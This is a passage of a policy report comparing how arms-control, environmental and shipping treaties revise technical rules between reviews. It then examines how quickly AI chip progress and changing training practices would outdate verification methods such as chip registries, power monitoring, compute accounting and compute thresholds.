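Before the 2026 conference, some people argued that the NPT does not really need an agreed final document because its daily technical work continues without one. The IAEA's record since 2005 supports this view. The law does too, since a failed conference leaves every obligation in place, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded reporters afterwards. LCNP (2022), a lawyers' group that campaigns for disarmament, judged that very little had been lost from any practical disarmament programme when the 2022 conference failed.

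Elbahtimy calls the argument "self-soothing" and misguided. He thinks a treaty's strength comes not only from its text but also from its political authority and its members' willingness to keep accepting and investing in it. Parties that fail three times to agree on what the treaty is for, or how to sustain it, are using up that authority. Albalawi and Burck make a related point about the CWC. A norm is a shared standard, so if members repeatedly fail to state it together, outsiders may doubt that they still share it.

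Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different periods. Inspectors can work for years under existing agreements while support for the next improvement declines. It is harder to say what evidence would reveal that decline.

**Fewer states accepting inspections** would be the most direct sign that failed conferences weaken verification. So far, though, more states have Additional Protocols in force than before the failures of 2015 and 2022. This count would be slow to reveal a problem, because states seldom give up a protocol.

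**Refusals of access** are another possible sign, but Iran's is a poor test because its officials' explanations don't depend on what happened at a review conference. Its ambassador said the military strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", and its president wanted any inspections to be part of a diplomatic deal.

**Deadlock inside the standing bodies** would be more worrying, since the case for not needing a final document relies on them. In September 2026 the IAEA's General Conference failed to agree on any of its five usual resolutions, including the one on safeguards, according to Russia's mission in Vienna, as reported by the Russian state news agency in РИА Новости's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). These resolutions set priorities for the IAEA's staff. In its 2024 safeguards resolution, for example, the conference requested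 the report that describes the revised State-level method. The 2026 conference still adopted an Egyptian resolution calling for safeguards at all nuclear facilities in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026).

The governments that deadlocked in Vienna would probably have disagreed even if the NPT conference in New York had not failed four months earlier, because the same governments had brought the same quarrels to both meetings. The OPCW's history also suggests that the quarrel comes before the failed conference. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, concluded that the split over investigating attacks in Syria had effectively destroyed the OPCW's habit of deciding by consensus, at least in the short term. That split opened with the vote of June 2018, five months before the review conference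 failed. *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019) reports that, just before the review, members also voted 99 to 27 to pass a budget that they would normally have agreed without a vote.

Elbahtimy's view would have better support if governments with no stake in Iran, Ukraine or Syria began to put off protocols, withhold experts or cut funding after the conferences failed. Disputes over those three countries could not easily explain such changes. A government that cited the failed conferences as its reason for refusing an inspection would be stronger evidence still. The closest example so far is the American delegate's closing remark in 2026 that the world may have seen "the end of the relevancy" of the review process. But the delegate was talking only about the conferences, and the United States later backed the Board's resolution demanding that Iran meet its safeguards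 obligations.

### Attempts to repair the process

NPT parties made their most ambitious attempt to fix the review process in 1995, as part of the deal to extend the treaty. Decision 1, reprinted in NTI's *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference*, states that review conferences should "look forward as well as back" and allows the main committees to set up smaller bodies for specific issues. In 2000 the parties added that the preparatory committee should try to agree on recommendations before each conference. The committee preparing for the 2022 conference spent several meetings trying to do so and failed.

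Since Decision 1, the parties have reached agreement at two of six conferences, compared with two of four before 1995. These numbers are too small to show that the reform made failure more likely, but failure clearly remained common. The reform may even have made full agreement harder, because the parties now have to agree on a plan for the future as well as an assessment of the past. According to UNIDIR, they agreed on both without caveats only in 2000.

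The other agreements depended on not requiring states to agree on everything in a single document. For example, the 1985 text recorded a disagreement over nuclear tests, and the 1995 conference passed separate decisions. Presidents and delegates improvised these approaches, and no rule requires the next conference to try them.

The 2022 conference failed, but it did agree to set up a working group on strengthening the review process. The group met in 2023 but could not agree on recommendations. The 2026 drafts returned to the subject with a plan to question the five nuclear-weapon states about their national reports. Under the 21 May version, each of the five would have its own session at review conferences, and UNODA would collect questions from other parties in advance. By midnight Viet had limited the sessions to the next review cycle, removed the requirement for interactive discussion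 and moved them to a "private plenary". The United States later offered to adopt these paragraphs, among others, separately. They could have made the nuclear-weapon states more answerable to other parties, but they would not have changed IAEA inspections.

The day before the 2026 conference closed, the Netherlands and several other countries proposed the simpler change of holding the next review in 2030, after two preparatory sessions instead of three. This would have returned the conferences to years ending in 0 and 5, the schedule the parties had kept until 2015. The proposal needed consensus and did not get enough support, and Elbahtimy was surprised that its sponsors introduced it without securing more beforehand. The parties instead chose to hold the twelfth review conference (Elbahtimy calls it the thirteenth) in New York in 2031, with preparatory sessions in 2028, 2029 and 2030. Holding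 the review a year earlier would not have stopped any one party from blocking the final document.

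## How have other treaties updated technical rules between reviews?

Some treaties let members change technical rules without waiting for a review conference or ratifying an amendment. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals at a yearly meeting, and many shipping rules take effect automatically unless enough governments object. Commissions of the parties to two military agreements, the Open Skies Treaty and New START, could change the equipment that inspectors and observers used.

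### Tightening chemical limits under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties meet every year and can change it in two ways. An *adjustment* alters the limits on a chemical the protocol already lists and binds every party without new ratification. Adding a chemical requires an *amendment*, which binds only the governments that ratify it.

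Every adjustment must be based on an expert assessment. Article 6 of the *Montreal Protocol* requires the parties to assess its controls at least every four years, using reports from panels of specialists in science, technology and economics. Under Article 2(9), the secretariat must send out any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties first try to reach consensus, and if they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote. An adopted adjustment normally takes effect six months after the United Nations notifies governments.

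In 1995 the parties used this procedure in Vienna to tighten the limit on HCFCs, which industry was using to replace more damaging chemicals. According to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, they replaced the words "three point one" with "two point eight" in one paragraph, lowering the percentage used to calculate the ceiling on each developed country's HCFC consumption. They adopted the change on 7 December 1995, and it took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The process took eight months from adoption, or at least fourteen counting the six months' notice before the meeting. Fixed waiting periods account for twelve of the fourteen.

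Other adjustments took about as long. Those agreed in June 1990 were in force by March 1991, and those agreed in November 1992 were in force by September 1993. The 1990 meeting also adopted an amendment to add new chemicals, but the amendment took effect only in August 1992, and only for governments that had ratified it.

A country that votes against an adjustment is still bound by it, so the voting rule matters. Adjustments originally needed a two-thirds majority that included parties responsible for at least half of total consumption, which gave the biggest consumers a strong position. The 1990 amendment, as reproduced by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced the consumption condition with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, so either group can block an adjustment but no single country can.

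The 1995 adjustment changed how much countries could consume but left the verification rules unchanged. Governments report their own figures under the protocol. The case is good evidence that a large treaty can revise a numerical limit in about a year, but much weaker evidence that one can revise inspection rules.

### Replacing film under the Open Skies Treaty

Members of the Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, may fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to photograph military sites. The treaty had 34 parties in 2010, though the United States and Russia have since left. The treaty text (Government of Canada, *Treaty On Open Skies*, 2002) allows four types of sensor and limits how much detail each may record. Cameras may not distinguish objects less than 30 centimetres apart, a limit that still lets them identify a tank. The negotiators specified black-and-white film for ordinary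 cameras.

All the parties sit on the Open Skies Consultative Commission, which meets monthly in Vienna and decides by consensus. Under Article X, the commission can update sensor types and capabilities, and these updates "shall not be deemed to be amendments". It can also revise flight quotas, cost shares, data-sharing arrangements and minor technical matters. One objection can block either a commission decision or a formal amendment, but only an amendment must also be ratified.

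The commission used this power to move from film to digital cameras. Its working group on sensors had not met since 1997 when it restarted in February 2005, and the aircraft were still carrying cameras based on 1960s technology. The group's American chair, Scott Simmons, described the next five years in the Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010):

- **2005:** The group rewrote the rules on recording media to allow DVDs and hard drives, and agreed a common format for digital images.
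- **2006–07:** It tested infrared sensors in Turkey and Sardinia and revised the rules for them, then turned to digital cameras.
- **2008:** Seven manufacturers presented their cameras. The United States flew several digital sensors over a test target in Ohio and gave the other parties the data.
- **2009:** Delegates practised analysing digital images and began to agree on specifications.
- **May 2010:** The commission approved digital cameras.

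The decision on digital cameras took three to four years. Simmons dates the start of the work to 2007, while Spitzer (2023), in *Open Skies in Turbulence*, dates it to 2006 and attributes the length of the talks mainly to Russian reservations. The decision classed digital cameras as video cameras, a category already in the treaty. This probably helped, because the treaty required film only for ordinary cameras.

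Even after the cameras were approved, other parties had to certify each aircraft and its sensors before it could make treaty flights. A Russian An-30 passed in 2014, according to the Arms Control Center, about eight years after the talks began. Certification was demanding. In June 2016, 64 experts from 22 countries examined Russian digital equipment that had already been through about 300 flight and ground tests, Ruaviation reported. Cost was another reason for the delay. In *Transition to the Digital Future*, Simmons (2010) told delegates that it was the main reason most parties had no definite plans to switch.

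The treaty's parties also hold review conferences every five years. The first, in February 2005, ended without an agreed final document because Turkey objected to a reference to Cyprus's application to join. But the sensor group restarted around the time of that conference, so the review may have prompted the work. A more definite reason was that the commission's decisions on video, infrared and recording media were all due to expire at the end of 2005, so the parties had to return to the rules whether or not the conference succeeded. Kodak later created another deadline by announcing that it would stop making two of its three types of film for Open Skies flights.

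The second review conference met in June 2010, a month after the camera decision, and endorsed it. Spitzer concludes that the conference "has reviewed but not mandated", much like the NPT conferences that welcomed changes the IAEA's Board had already made.

Unrelated disputes disrupted the commission as well as the conferences. From January 2011 Turkey refused to accept any agenda that mentioned Cyprus's application, while Greece and others refused to remove it. The commission held no regular decision-making session until October, and Spitzer feared that the dispute would delay certification of Russia's new aircraft. The treaty does provide for deadlock over flight quotas. If the parties cannot agree on a state's yearly quota within three weeks, the previous year's quota continues.

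### What New START's commission could change

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired on 5 February 2026. With only two parties, it had no review conferences. Instead, a Bilateral Consultative Commission was supposed to meet in Geneva at least twice a year.

The commission could rewrite the treaty's Protocol, including the annexes that set out how inspections worked, as long as the changes did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Any other change was an amendment and had to be ratified. The State Department fact sheet *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010) explains that this limit protected the US Senate's role in approving treaties. But no outside body decided which rights were substantive, so in practice the two governments had to agree on that too.

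The two sides signed eight agreements between 2012 and 2017, all published with the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012). Each took effect on the day they signed it. Some were purely administrative. In October 2015, for example, they replaced one sentence of the Protocol to change when they held a yearly discussion.

Other agreements changed what inspectors did. In April 2017 the two sides revised the list of American radiation detectors and agreed that any detector found to measure radiation other than neutrons must leave the country. A February 2014 agreement let inspectors confirm that the covers hiding the warheads on Trident II submarine missiles during inspections were in the same position as at an earlier demonstration. American staff would measure a cover's position twice while inspectors watched, and the average had to be within three centimetres of an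 agreed figure.

The agreements took effect the day they were signed, but the commission may have worked more slowly than that suggests, because the agreements do not record when either side first proposed a change. The 2014 agreement refers to a demonstration at an American submarine base in February 2005, nine years before the signing and six years before New START entered into force. The two sides had evidently been discussing the covers under an earlier treaty.

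The commission could not change the treaty's main limits, such as the ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads per side. A party could ask it to consider whether a new kind of weapon fell under the treaty, but extending the limits to another country, such as China, would have needed a new agreement. The day after New START expired, the United States told the Conference on Disarmament that the limits were no longer relevant. Its statement, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cited one power's rapidly growing arsenal and another's development of weapons the treaty did not cover. In the American view, then, the most important rules had become outdated while the commission was updating detectors and covers.

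The commission also depended on both governments attending. New START required them to agree there each year on the number of missile launches for which they would exchange telemetry, the technical data a missile broadcasts in flight. Russia refused to meet, so the two governments did not agree on a number, and in 2023 the United States said it would not share its own data. Unlike the Open Skies flight quotas, the telemetry exchange did not continue at the previous year's level.

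A fallback for the yearly decision might not have helped, because Russia had also been refusing inspections since August 2022, even though the treaty gave the United States a right to them without a yearly decision. Russia blamed travel restrictions that kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty.

### Silence as consent in shipping

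Amendments to shipping conventions used to take effect only after enough governments had individually accepted them. The 1960 safety convention, known as SOLAS, required acceptance by two-thirds of its members. Members adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances, according to *Conventions*, a guide by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Many governments had not completed the paperwork, even though they had not rejected the changes.

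For a new SOLAS convention in 1974, they reversed the rule. Under *tacit acceptance*, a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object. The steps are:

1. A government proposes an amendment, and IMO circulates it at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, with all parties to SOLAS entitled to take part, adopts it by a two-thirds vote.
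3. Governments normally have two years to object, though the committee can shorten this to one.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors control at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the period for objections ends.

The procedure keeps inaction from blocking a rule, but a government that objects is not bound by the rule while its objection stands.

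IMO reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. In a typical case listed by i-law, a legal database, amendments adopted in May 2018 took effect on 1 January 2020, about 19 months later. Including the six months' circulation before adoption, the process took at least 25 months from the proposal. But amendments adopted in May 2016 also took effect on 1 January 2020, after more than three and a half years. IMO members could move faster, but they generally choose to bring SOLAS changes into force together at predictable four-year intervals, so that shipbuilders and owners can prepare for several at once.

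The 1974 SOLAS convention does not allow tacit acceptance of amendments to its articles or to Chapter I, which contains the general rules on surveying ships and issuing safety certificates. Those rules are the closest thing SOLAS has to a verification system. When governments wanted to harmonise the surveys in 1988, they had to adopt a separate protocol, which did not take effect until February 2000.

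Tacit acceptance also does not help governments agree on an amendment. In April 2025 IMO members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would set a fuel standard for ships and put a price on their greenhouse gas emissions. They planned to add it to MARPOL, a pollution convention that also uses tacit acceptance. In October 2025 they voted to delay adoption for a year, after opposition from a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia (Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026)).

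IMO delegates did not vote on the Net-Zero Framework when they met again in the week to 4 December 2026. By then, some delegations had argued that compulsory payments did not belong in that part of MARPOL, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). Delegates agreed only on an outline for a new text. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the rules would now take effect in 2029, two years later than planned. IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, saying that a split could complicate later work, including on verification.

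### What made some changes faster

| Procedure | Who decides | Is an objector bound? | What needs a fuller procedure | Time in one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Yearly meeting, by consensus or a two-thirds vote | Yes | Adding chemicals | At least 14 months to tighten the HCFC limit |
| Open Skies commission decision | All parties, by consensus | One objection stops the decision | Most changes beyond sensors, quotas, costs and data sharing | 3–4 years to approve digital cameras, and about 4 more to certify an aircraft |
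| New START commission agreement | Both parties | One objection stops the decision | Substantive rights and obligations | In force on signature in 2017; length of earlier talks unknown |
| SOLAS tacit acceptance | IMO committee, by a two-thirds vote, then no objection from too many governments | No | Articles and general survey rules | At least 25 months for the May 2018 amendments |

Small membership does not explain the differences very well. New START's two parties could put a change into effect on the day they signed it, but either could also stop the commission from working, as Russia did. The Montreal Protocol had far more parties than Open Skies but changed its HCFC limit in less than half the time.

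The type of question seems to matter more. In Vienna the parties were choosing a number, and the experts had already done their assessment. The Open Skies delegates had to find out what digital cameras could record, write tests for them and satisfy Russia that the images would stay within the treaty's limits. That technical work took years, even though film was disappearing and almost everyone stood to gain from cheaper equipment. The New START agreements dealt with narrower points, such as the position of a cover.

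Shared interests helped too. Developing countries could accept tighter controls under the Montreal Protocol more easily because a special fund helped them pay for the change. IMO members had no such shared interest in carbon pricing, and a procedure that works well for ship safety has not produced a decision on it.

Only the two military commissions changed how parties checked on each other, and both needed the consent of every party. The Montreal Protocol lets a majority bind a minority, but on chemical limits rather than inspections. Members of the 1974 SOLAS convention can opt out of technical amendments, and changes to its general survey rules must go through the slower procedure. None of the four treaties let a majority use the faster procedure to impose a new inspection method on a government that objected.

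## How quickly do AI chips and training practices outdate a verification method?

Open Skies parties took about eight years to go from their first talks on digital cameras to a certified aircraft. Film still worked in the meantime, so the delay did limited damage. Inspectors under an AI agreement might have less time, because developers buy faster chips almost every year and keep changing how they train models. These changes can make a verification method unreliable even if nobody cheats.

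### The pace of chips and training

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that follows the industry. The table shows this and four other trends compounded over five years, the usual gap between review conferences. The first four rates are Epoch AI's, and the last is a 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI and MIT, based on models from 2012 to 2023.

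| Trend | Rate | After five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5 times a year | About 3,000 times as much |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year | About 100 times as much |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times a year | About 7 times as much |
| Length of leading training runs | 1.4 times a year | About 5 times as long |
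| Compute needed to reach a given performance | Halves every eight months | Less than 1% of the original amount |

Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer once they reach about nine months, which may happen at leading developers around 2027. Developers could then use more chips at once or spread a run across more sites.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, used to release a new generation about every two years: the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. It now plans new hardware every year, its vice-president Ian Buck said in a talk (Andy730, *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*). Those plans can slip. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive promised "giant amounts" of the new Vera Rubin machines but did not address rumours that a later rack design had moved from 2027 to 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera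 Rubin*).

Developers have also changed how they use compute. Most of it used to go to initial training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They now use more for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores, and for inference, which means running the finished model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that inference already used about four times as much compute as training, and predicts that inference's share will grow.

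### METR's findings at Anthropic

AI may be shortening these intervals further by helping with the research. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

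Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

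For verification, the cause of the acceleration matters as much as its speed. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If METR is right, Anthropic is probably getting more capability from each unit of compute, and inspectors who count only compute would not notice the gain.

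The evidence has serious gaps. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the rest concerns tasks with clear right answers. But even the lower estimate matters for a treaty. With five years between reviews, progress at 1.4 times the old pace would equal seven years of earlier progress, and progress at 1.9 times would equal nine and a half.

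### Chip registries and counts

A registry lists AI chips with their owners and locations. Inspectors can check it by visiting sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave unnoticed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think countries could start such visits immediately if they had access to the sites. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because chips pass through a narrow supply chain.

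The method assumes that the registry covers every kind of chip that matters, and that the number of chips roughly measures computing power. A new chip generation can break both assumptions within a year or two, because the registry needs a new entry and a site can do the same work with fewer chips. To avoid this, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale computing as the work of thousands of "high-end" chips, without naming a model. The paper notes that today's industrial computing power may later be available in ordinary consumer equipment. Its definition lasts longer, but somebody still has to decide each year which chips are high-end.

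A registry also depends on inspectors being able to watch the factories. Chinese companies such as Huawei design their own AI chips and can have them made in China. Inspectors could count those chips if China joined the agreement, but if it stayed out, the registry would become less complete as Chinese factories produced more of them.

Some proposals would build verification into the chips, for example by having each one prove its location or record the work it does. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty most needs are the least developed. He cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. The total, five and a half to eight years, is longer than a review cycle, so governments would need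 to choose a design well before they knew how developers would train models by the time it was ready.

### Data centre inspection

Inspecting data centres works best if developers train large models at a few big sites. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has computing power equivalent to about 1.5 million H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. A building that size would be hard to hide, and inspectors could go on counting chips and checking seals in much the same way for many years.

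The rule for choosing which sites to inspect would age much faster. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) describe new training algorithms that need less communication between chips, so a developer can divide a run among several sites. They warn that this makes training harder to detect and shut down. Scher and Thiergart think groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so inspectors may need to monitor relatively small data centres. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it requires fewer updates between machines than initial training does.

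A size threshold for inspection assumes that splitting a training run to stay below it is too slow or expensive to be worthwhile. That assumption depends on current algorithms, and researchers are working to make splitting faster and cheaper. Inspectors also cannot focus only on the best-known developers. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute lies outside the leading companies, although those companies' share is rising.

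Inspectors who estimate a site's capacity from its electricity supply rely on a ratio of chips to megawatts, which can become outdated. Buck says that power-management software can let operators fit up to 40% more racks into the same supply, which would make the old ratio too low. The ratio would change again with the next generation of chips.

### Power and network monitoring

A power meter can help inspectors find out what chips are doing. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again. Their power use rises and falls with this cycle, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations where the operator did nothing to disguise the training, it caught at least 96% of training runs declared as inference,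 with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needed only a meter taking two readings a second.

The detector relies on the chips working in step. Developers who moved away from synchronous training for efficiency would unintentionally remove the signal it detects. Energy storage, which operators may install to protect the grid from sudden swings in demand, can also flatten this signal. Inspectors could restore it by putting a second meter between the storage and the chips, but only if the agreement allowed them to add one before the next review. The team's evidence comes from a model of a data centre, and they have not yet tested the detector on measurements from a real one.

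Closer measurements give more detail but depend more on the particular chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data. They have not established whether it works on other chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, use nine readings, such as temperature and memory use, that Nvidia has built into its chips since its Pascal generation of 2016. Nvidia has kept these readings through a decade of new designs, which suggests that the method could go out of date slowly at sites that use only Nvidia's chips. At a site with Huawei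 chips, inspectors would need equivalent readings and would have to retest the classifier.

Scher and Thiergart also propose restricting the network connections between small groups of chips, for example groups of 128. The connections would carry enough data for a model to answer users but too little for a group to contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Advances in low-communication training threaten this check because they reduce the amount of data that groups must exchange during training. The limit would have to fall accordingly, and might eventually interfere with permitted inference.

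*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at a site's outside link, which depends less on the type of chip. Inspectors would store fingerprints of the data entering and leaving the site and use them later to check the operator's declarations. This should keep working when the chips change, as long as all traffic still passes through the monitored link.

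*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to switch off the affected chips if its technical body decided that current verification methods no longer gave enough assurance. Inspectors would check that the chips stayed off. This rule would give operators a strong reason to help find a replacement method. It would also give the technical body great power over a valuable industry, which many governments would probably resist.

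### Checks on training records

Under compute accounting, a data centre records what its chips have done and shows that too little time is left over for a prohibited training run. To test the records, inspectors rerun parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results.

The principle of accounting for every chip-hour could last for decades, because each hour must be either used for some task or left idle. The calculations behind it need updating more often. Inspectors must know how much useful work a given chip should do in an hour, which changes with new hardware and software. They also need trusted computers that can repeat the work. Reinforcement learning complicates the records, since the model produces much of its own training material by attempting tasks. A log of initial training would leave out a large part of how the model acquired its abilities,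 so Baker and colleagues extend the checks to inference.

Even an unchanged error margin can become a problem as sites grow. Suppose inspectors can account for 98% of the chip time at a site with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. The remaining 2% is equivalent to 30,000 H100s. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they could complete 10^25 operations in less than ten days. At a site with 15,000 H100s, the same 2% would take more than two and a half years. A margin that is acceptable in one review cycle could therefore conceal a large training run in the next.

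### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold assumes that the amount of computation used to train a model is a good guide to what it can do, but this assumption can fail in two ways. As leading developers use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the best. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the EU's threshold of 10^25. Better algorithms also let developers build a model of a given ability with less compute, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

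Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, makes the second problem worse. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) reports that, for small models, learning from a large model's reasoning is cheaper and more effective than direct reinforcement learning. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives compute-efficient recipes for distillation. A threshold that counts only the small model's own training leaves out the much larger run that produced the model it learned from. Inspectors would have to ask where the training data came from as well as how many operations the developer used.

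Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer during use, or inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could make a model below a training-compute threshold as capable as one above it. The main limit he identifies is that many ways of adding inference compute stop helping after a point. He suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from extra inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing compute thresholds it examines covers inference, but concludes that they are still useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

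Baker and colleagues think limiting compute probably cannot keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments had time to prepare before others could build models with the same capabilities. That more modest role seems right, and a threshold for that purpose has to rise with the leading models.

### A method fixed in 2021 and reviewed in 2026

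Suppose governments had agreed on a verification method at the end of 2021 and scheduled the first review for the end of 2026. They list Nvidia's A100 and its existing rivals in a registry, and inspect any site with at least 5,000 listed chips. Developers must declare initial training runs above 10^24 operations, about the compute used in the largest language-model training runs at the time. Inspectors estimate the compute for each run from the size of the model.

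| Date | What changed | What would have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | DeepMind showed that a model a quarter the size of an earlier one could outperform it with the same compute, by learning from more data | Estimates based on model size could be too low by a factor of four |
| Late 2022 | Nvidia began shipping the H100, about three times as fast as the A100 for this work | The registry omits the new chip; about 1,600 H100s match the 5,000 A100s that trigger an inspection |
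| 2023 | The computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold | Inspectors have staff and budgets for a much smaller industry |
| September 2024 | OpenAI released its first reasoning models | The threshold leaves out reinforcement learning and inference |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek released small models distilled from its R1 reasoning model | Declarations do not show where a small model's abilities came from |
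| July 2025 | xAI released Grok 4 | The largest known run is 500 times the threshold, which now covers many ordinary models |
| June to October 2026 | Researchers published new ways to detect training from power use and chip readings | Inspectors cannot use them without a new decision |

The estimates based on model size would have become unreliable within three months, and the registry would have been out of date within about a year. The review would have come four years after that. Governments could have prevented some of this by defining chips by performance and sites by total computing power, which would have covered the H100 from the start. They could also have tied the threshold to the largest recent runs. Drafting rules to handle the change of September 2024 would have been harder, because few people in 2021 expected reasoning models to become so important. Epoch AI's capabilities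 index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning.

The last row shows a different kind of loss, because verification research is also moving quickly and a fixed method would prevent inspectors from benefiting from it. In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study that measured how often power monitoring misclassified other computing as training. By October, Kimpson and colleagues had measured this, at least in simulation.

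### What changes slowly

Some of what inspectors would rely on has changed much less since 2021. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre using a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a million American homes, takes around two years to build, so inspectors would have plenty of time to notice the construction. They can also often learn about the largest sites in advance. For example, Meta's Hyperion is expected to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028.

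Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. New factories take years to build, so inspectors stationed at the existing ones would rarely need a new procedure. But Ansari warns that chipmaking is becoming less concentrated, perhaps about as fast as engineers can develop and install the on-chip mechanisms a treaty would need.

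Methods that rely on people become outdated most slowly. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes among their six main types of verification. An engineer can report a secret training run whatever chips it uses. How well this works depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are to their employer, which could change if AI systems took over much of their work.

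| How often it needs revision | What needs revising | What would force a change |
|---|---|---|
| Within months | Compute thresholds | Growth in training compute, better algorithms, distillation |
| Within months | List of registered chips and their speeds | A new chip, now expected yearly |
| Within months | Software that recognises training from power use or chip readings | New chips, training practices or power equipment |
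| Within years | Size limit for inspecting sites; limits on connections between chips | Cheaper training across several sites |
| Within years | Trusted computers for rerunning work; security features in chips | Several new chip generations |
| Rarely | Counting chips on site; monitoring chip factories | Advanced chipmaking spreading to many more companies |
| Rarely | The duty to account for all chip time; interviews and whistleblower programmes | AI replacing most of the staff who would know |

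The boundaries are a judgement based on the rates above, and faster progress would move some entries up. Most methods also appear in more than one group. The procedure for counting chips is stable, but inspectors need an up-to-date list of which chips to count. A treaty can account for chip time the same way for decades, but its estimate of what each chip can do in an hour may be out of date by the next product launch.

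## How often are existing and proposed AI rules revised?

The United States has been revising a technical definition of AI chips since October 2022, when it restricted their sale to China. The chips kept changing, partly because Nvidia designed new ones to fit the rules. Inspectors under a treaty would also have to deal with changing chips.

### American limits on chip exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first limits on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. It performs 312 trillion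 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges data with other chips at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

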